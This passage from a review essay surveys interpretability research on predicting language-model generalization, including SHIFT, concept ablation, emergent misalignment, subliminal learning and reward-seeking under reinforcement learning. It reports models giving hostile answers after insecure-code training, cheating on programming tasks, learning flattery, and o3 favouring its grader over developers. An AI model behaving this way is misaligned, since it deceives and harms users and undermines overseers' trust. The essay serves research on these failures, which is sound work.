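But the names were sometimes useful. In a task to tell human writing from a chatbot's, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the chatbot's texts usually ended in a period, while the human texts often ended in a space. They later found they could have learned this from the ordinary classifier too, by looking at which words and symbols it responded to most strongly.

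These results concern one way of dividing up a model's activations, and a better one might give different results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from about 14 months of research and found no significant improvement over time. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a feature found in chat conversations and linked to refusing requests didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

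### Explanations that depend on the examples

The living-room feature was partly a product of the English examples that researchers used to find it. Circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior, can also depend on the examples used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few pictures of crocodiles with other pictures of crocodiles can change which parts of a network appear to recognize them.

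To address this, they repeat the search many times, deleting a random selection of the pictures each time, and keep only the parts that almost every search finds. They prove that changing a limited number of pictures then leaves the result the same. For example, if each search deletes each picture with probability 0.9 and a part must appear in more than 90% of searches, the guarantee covers any four additions, removals or replacements.

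The guarantee doesn't cover pictures from a new source, but the stable circuits, run without the rest of the network, were also up to 56% more accurate on those than circuits found in the usual way. They were smaller, too. In the crocodile example, the method kept a part that responded to teeth and removed one that responded to birds. A person would probably have made the same choice, but the method doesn't rely on anyone judging what is plausible.

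### Causes, signs and plausible stories

A mechanism identified by intervention, a mechanism that seems plausible and an internal sign that predicts behavior are three different things. They match in some of the experimental cases and differ in several others.

| Pattern inside the model | Plausible? | Effect of changing it | Prediction on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the name that appears once | Yes | Changes the answer as expected | Very good |
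| Some early steps in Huang and colleagues' tasks | Yes | Changes the answer as expected | Poor |
| Sign-matching heads for brackets | Yes | Removing them strengthens the rule | Good |
| Attention to the main helping verb | Yes | Almost none | Moderate |
| Five attention statistics | No clear meaning | Not tested | Good |
| Living-room feature | Yes | Not tested | Poor in French |

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found useful signs that didn't cause the behavior they predicted, while in the language-model experiment, Huang and colleagues found that causes were the most reliable signs. These findings are compatible because the two teams were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks that had learned from the same data. A side effect of learning the nesting rule can identify the networks that learned it, even if it plays no part in how they apply the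 rule. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether one model had answered a particular question correctly, so they needed evidence about what happened during that computation.

A sign that doesn't cause a behavior can stop predicting it when the circumstances that produced the sign change. The nesting head's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the networks came from new training settings. Predicting generalization from a model's internals therefore relies on a correlation that may itself fail to generalize. Intervening on the model can help show why the correlation holds, but an intervention on familiar data isn't a complete safeguard, because the bracket networks responded very differently on familiar and new strings.

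Plausibility was most useful when researchers knew the task well enough to say in advance what a network should compute and could then test whether it did. It was least useful when it rested only on a feature's name. Nearly every pattern in the table would look plausible to a reviewer, including those that predicted poorly, so plausibility would do little to distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

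### Prediction as a test of understanding

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should judge an explanation partly by whether it predicts a model's behavior on unseen inputs. Lee and colleagues also include prediction among their standards for the field, along with reproducibility and falsifiability. A research contest has now made this kind of prediction its goal.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that correctly solves a mathematics olympiad problem will still be right after the problem is changed. Entrants receive the problem, the model and the type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The organizers write a short program for each problem that calculates the correct answer for any new numbers, so they can create many variants and count the model's mistakes. An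 answer counts as fragile if the model gets most of the variants wrong.

In early trials with one model, a probe of its activations was right about 58% of the time, and a method based on signs of confidence during its reasoning about 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were roughly 8 and 10 percentage points, so the second method's lead is uncertain. The organizers scheduled the contest's final results for December 2026.

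The contest avoids one weakness of the radiology cases, because entrants must predict without knowing which models fail. Its success rates may still be higher than a buyer could expect, since the organizers plan to leave out cases where a model is neither clearly robust nor clearly fragile. Entrants may also use any statistic, including the model's confidence, and are ranked only by accuracy. The winning method might therefore predict failures well without explaining why they happen.

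## Can people foresee how a language model will generalize?

Li and colleagues could partly predict small networks' behavior from their attention patterns, but statistics with no clear meaning worked equally well. In several other experiments on language models, people examined what a model had learned, judged which parts made sense for the task, and removed the rest, which made the model generalize better. In others, training on narrow or harmless-looking data changed a model in ways that almost nobody expected.

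### Removing what looks irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession predicted the labels equally well. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

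The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, had mostly learned to classify people by gender. In the test it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

To correct this, the researchers used a method they call SHIFT. They first divided the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much the classifier depended on each one. For a biography x,

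effect of a feature = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, m rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, so the effect is about 0.4. This step needs only the biased training data. It left 67 features to examine.

The researchers then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession. One of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They set all 55 to zero and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier without those features on the same biased biographies.

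| Classifier | Right profession (%) | Answers matching gender (%) | Right profession in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

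With retraining, the classifier did as well overall as one trained on balanced data, although it had never seen a labeled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Choosing features by human judgment gave 88.5% accuracy, the same as a method that used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and the human choices did better in the worst group.

This is strong evidence that plausibility can decide between two explanations that fit the training data equally well. The training labels did not favor profession over gender, but the researchers knew that a man can be a nurse. They also needed parts of the model they could interpret. When they tried to judge individual neurons instead of features, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

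The test suited the method in two ways. The researchers had linked gender to profession in the training data themselves, so they knew to look for features related to gender. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier might overlook such features. The balanced test set also broke the same link that the researchers had removed from the classifier. If gender had still matched profession in the test data, the original classifier would have been right about 99% of the time, and SHIFT would have lowered its accuracy.

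### Larger models and automated judges

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied SHIFT to two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion parameters. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which uses regression to find influential features without switching anything off. A person still decides which features to remove. The table gives the percentage of professions each classifier got right on balanced data.

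| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Probe on a few features | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Without retraining, SHIFT helped much less than it had on the small model, and two simpler methods did much better. One of these, the concept bottleneck, bases its classification only on how strongly a biography relates to each concept on a list. After SHIFT, the measure of reliance on gender was within three points of the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores it, so the people who chose which features to remove don't seem to have missed gender. SHIFT more likely helped less because removing those features also removed information about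 profession, or disrupted a classifier that had learned to use them. Retraining the classifier on the biased data fixed the problem without making it rely on gender again.

The judgments remained accurate on larger models, but using them required an extra step. The advantage over the simpler methods also shrank to between one and four points. A developer with a good list of relevant concepts might get most of the benefit without inspecting any features.

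Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. The model read the five texts that activated a feature most strongly and the five words the feature promoted most, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers refined its instructions using 60 examples they had labeled by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and it tended to miss real relations.

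They scored each result as a share of the possible improvement:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original human version of SHIFT scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, before retraining. The automated version also improved biased classifiers on both the biographies and Amazon reviews, with both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

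It is less clear how much the judge contributed. When Karvonen and colleagues compared autoencoders, their scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge didn't change the ranking much. Gender labels were also a good substitute for the judge in finding the unwanted features. But using them requires someone to have already named and labeled the unwanted signal, which SHIFT was designed to avoid.

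### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent a model from learning such a rule during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Casademunt and colleagues look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning.

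If x is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the model continues its computation with

x′ = x − (x · v)v

For example, if x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). The part of x along v is removed and the rest is unchanged. Because the concept can't help the model fit the training examples, training probably won't strengthen the model's use of it.

Finding the directions takes human judgment. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and a statistical summary of how fine-tuning had changed the activations, then read the texts associated with each direction and chose which directions to block. They tried the method on three tasks. In two, as in the biography experiment, the training data fitted both an intended rule and an unintended one. In the third, they trained models to write insecure code, which can make a model give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.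 Blocking the chosen directions cut such answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task.

This shows that people can recognize some of the concepts through which the effects of training spread. It is weaker evidence that they can foresee the spread, because the researchers already knew what training on insecure code does to a model and could look for directions related to hostility or crime. A developer who expected only bad code would have had no reason to block either. The method also can't block a concept that no readable direction represents.

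### Insecure code and hostile answers

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a side effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. On eight selected questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave people, and some praised Nazi leaders.

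Before publishing, the researchers surveyed other people in the field. They mixed their real results into a long list of possible experiments and outcomes and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents rated the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Nazis and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) also says experts found the result highly unexpected.

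The survey is valuable because it was done before the result was public. Afterward, it was easy to say that a model trained to harm its users would of course turn out malicious. But ratings of surprise are not probabilities, and we can't use them to estimate how often these experts would be right about a typical fine-tuning experiment, partly because researchers are more likely to run such a survey when they have a strange result.

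The original experiments tested one explanation, that the model learns from the intention behind the code. In a second training set, the answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly hostile. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the hostility, which depended on the assistant in the examples appearing to deceive its users.

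In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found features that corresponded to kinds of character, including one they called a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give hostile answers, and suppressing it made a hostile model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behavior. On this account, the model already had a representation of malicious characters from its earlier training text, and fine-tuning on insecure code made that representation more active.

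If so, different kinds of harmful training should activate similar representations in the model. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers extracted a direction for hostile behavior from one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction from other models, which were trained on different data such as bad medical advice, made them much less hostile.

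These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a story that merely fits the result, but they explain a failure that researchers already knew about. The idea about intentions has since passed a harder test in a different kind of training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. If the model was learning that it was the sort of assistant that breaks rules, then telling it during training that cheating was acceptable should prevent the misbehavior elsewhere. It did, even though the model still learned to cheat.

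### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reader of the training data could at least have noticed that the code was harmful. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported a case with no such clue. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything besides numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

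Students also became hostile after training on numbers from a teacher that had been fine-tuned on insecure code, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The training data would have passed review by a person or a filter that judged it by its content.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the student and teacher start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about Jδ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to match the teacher's output, its own parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

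δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The numbers it writes depend on their sum, and its preference for owls depends only on the first. The teacher's first parameter goes up by 0.2, which raises the sum by 0.2. Training the student to match that sum raises both of its parameters by 0.1. The student now writes the teacher's numbers and has a stronger preference for owls than before.

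The argument depends on a shared starting point, and researchers can test whether this matters. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the preference usually didn't pass between them. One exception was a pair of OpenAI models that reportedly had the same starting point. In another test, small image networks learned to recognize handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on pictures of noise, even though those outputs had nothing to do with digits. The networks were right more than half the time, but only if they started from the teacher's initial parameters.

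The theorem covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes many steps on a filtered sample of the teacher's answers. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the preference's transfer in practice to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Leaving these out of training mostly stopped the transfer. So did small changes such as rewording the prompts, which suggests that the effect is fragile.

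### Known tasks and unfamiliar training

The people who used SHIFT had a much easier question to answer than the experts in the survey. They knew what professors and nurses do, and they only had to decide whether each of 67 features was related to that work. The researchers had already calculated that the classifier depended on those features, so nobody had to guess what it had learned.

The experts had to predict which of a model's many behaviors would change when it was trained on insecure code. A security engineer could have pointed to every flaw in the 6,000 examples, but that expertise is about code, not about how training changes a model. The change depended on a mechanism inside the model, and few people had any experience of how it worked. In the owl experiment, knowledge of the subject didn't help because the training data consisted of numbers.

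People who were wrong about an unfamiliar process could soon make useful predictions, once they had replaced a general sense of what was likely with a specific claim about training. Researchers used a hypothesis about intentions to predict that permission to cheat would prevent wider harm, and they could predict from the theorem that a different starting point would block the transfer.

We can't estimate an error rate from these surprises, just as we can't from the famous radiology failures. Most fine-tuning does roughly what its designers intend, but researchers rarely publish a paper just to report that.

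### Training as selection

People lack the experience to foresee how a language model will generalize, but with a theory of training they wouldn't need it. Several recent proposals treat reinforcement learning as a form of selection. In this kind of training, a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones.

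*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of reasoning becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behavior that training reinforces, and that its final share also depends on how likely it was at the start. It compares this to updating a prior probability with evidence. It treats a "motivation" only as a convenient description of what a language model does, so its forecasts could be good even if nothing inside the language model resembled a motive.

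Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the idea into an equation. Let s measure how much of some trait an answer shows, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the text, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, with s = 1, and the other half don't, with s = 0. If a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of each other answer by 0.9, the average of ωs is 0.55. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.05, so flattery rises from 50% to 55%.

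The reward doesn't appear in the equation. A trait can spread because it often accompanies whatever earns the reward, which the researchers call hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that never affected the reward still became more common when it was correlated with good answers, and less common when correlated with bad ones. The trait couldn't spread if no answer showed it at the start.

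They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

A person could have predicted this with simple arithmetic. If the model can't yet solve the problems and suggestions are right half the time, following a suggestion earns the reward 50% of the time, while picking one of the other three options earns it about 17% of the time. The advantage disappears when suggestions are right only a quarter of the time, because every option is then equally likely to be right. The forecast requires knowing the reward rule and roughly what the model can already do, but it doesn't require a theory of mind for language models.

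The equation was not used to forecast anything in this experiment, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. The equation has to hold because it follows from the definitions, so the close match that Soubki and colleagues report shows that they could estimate its terms accurately from samples. They also propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, but they tested it on flattery and on some internal features in arithmetic training. The proposal still needs its own test, because the insecure-code models learned by imitating examples, without any reward.

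*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast based on two measurements of the model before reinforcement learning: how common a behavior already is, and its advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its rewards are above those of the alternatives. The developers fitted one constant for the speed of learning on a single training run and used it for all the others. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. This was better than a forecast based only on the best results the starting model could produce in several attempts.

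With a correlation of 0.79, the forecasts account for about 62% of the variation in the gains. That is far better than the surveyed experts' intuitions about insecure code would have done, but the task was also easier because the forecasts concern behaviors that the developers had chosen to reward and could measure in advance. The calculation omits any behavior that nobody thinks to measure, which would have included hostility in a coding model.

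Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings. Seeking reward for its own sake is one such strategy. A model that works out what its grader rewards can do so on any task, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting.

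Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why variety might matter. Suppose a specialized trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking in every setting, and each of 20 rounds of training doubles the weight of any strategy that earned a reward.

| Number of settings | Growth of each specialized trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Which is more common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000 times | about 1,000,000 times | The trick, by 1,000 to 1 |
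| 2 | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times | About equal |
| 20 | 2 times | about 1,000,000 times | Reward-seeking, by about 500 to 1 |

Training strengthens reward-seeking in every setting but each trick only in its own. This assumes that reward-seeking and the tricks earn equal rewards, and that reward-seeking learned in one setting carries over fully to the others. The second assumption is itself a claim about generalization.

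*Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability increased the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Van der Weij's team checked the decomposition on several training procedures and models, which supports its account of changes in a trait. To test the prediction about variety, researchers need a separate experiment that trains copies of one model on more and less varied tasks with the same amount of computing.

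The existing experiments on reward-seeking test whether it grows as reinforcement learning continues, which is a different question. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it did in OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

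The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it does show that "more reinforcement learning makes a model seek reward" is too simple a rule to forecast with. The selection account allows for both outcomes, since reward-seeking should spread only where it is already present and earns more reward than the alternatives. But the theory would succeed as a forecast only if someone measured both factors in a model like Olmo before training and correctly predicted whether reward-seeking would increase.
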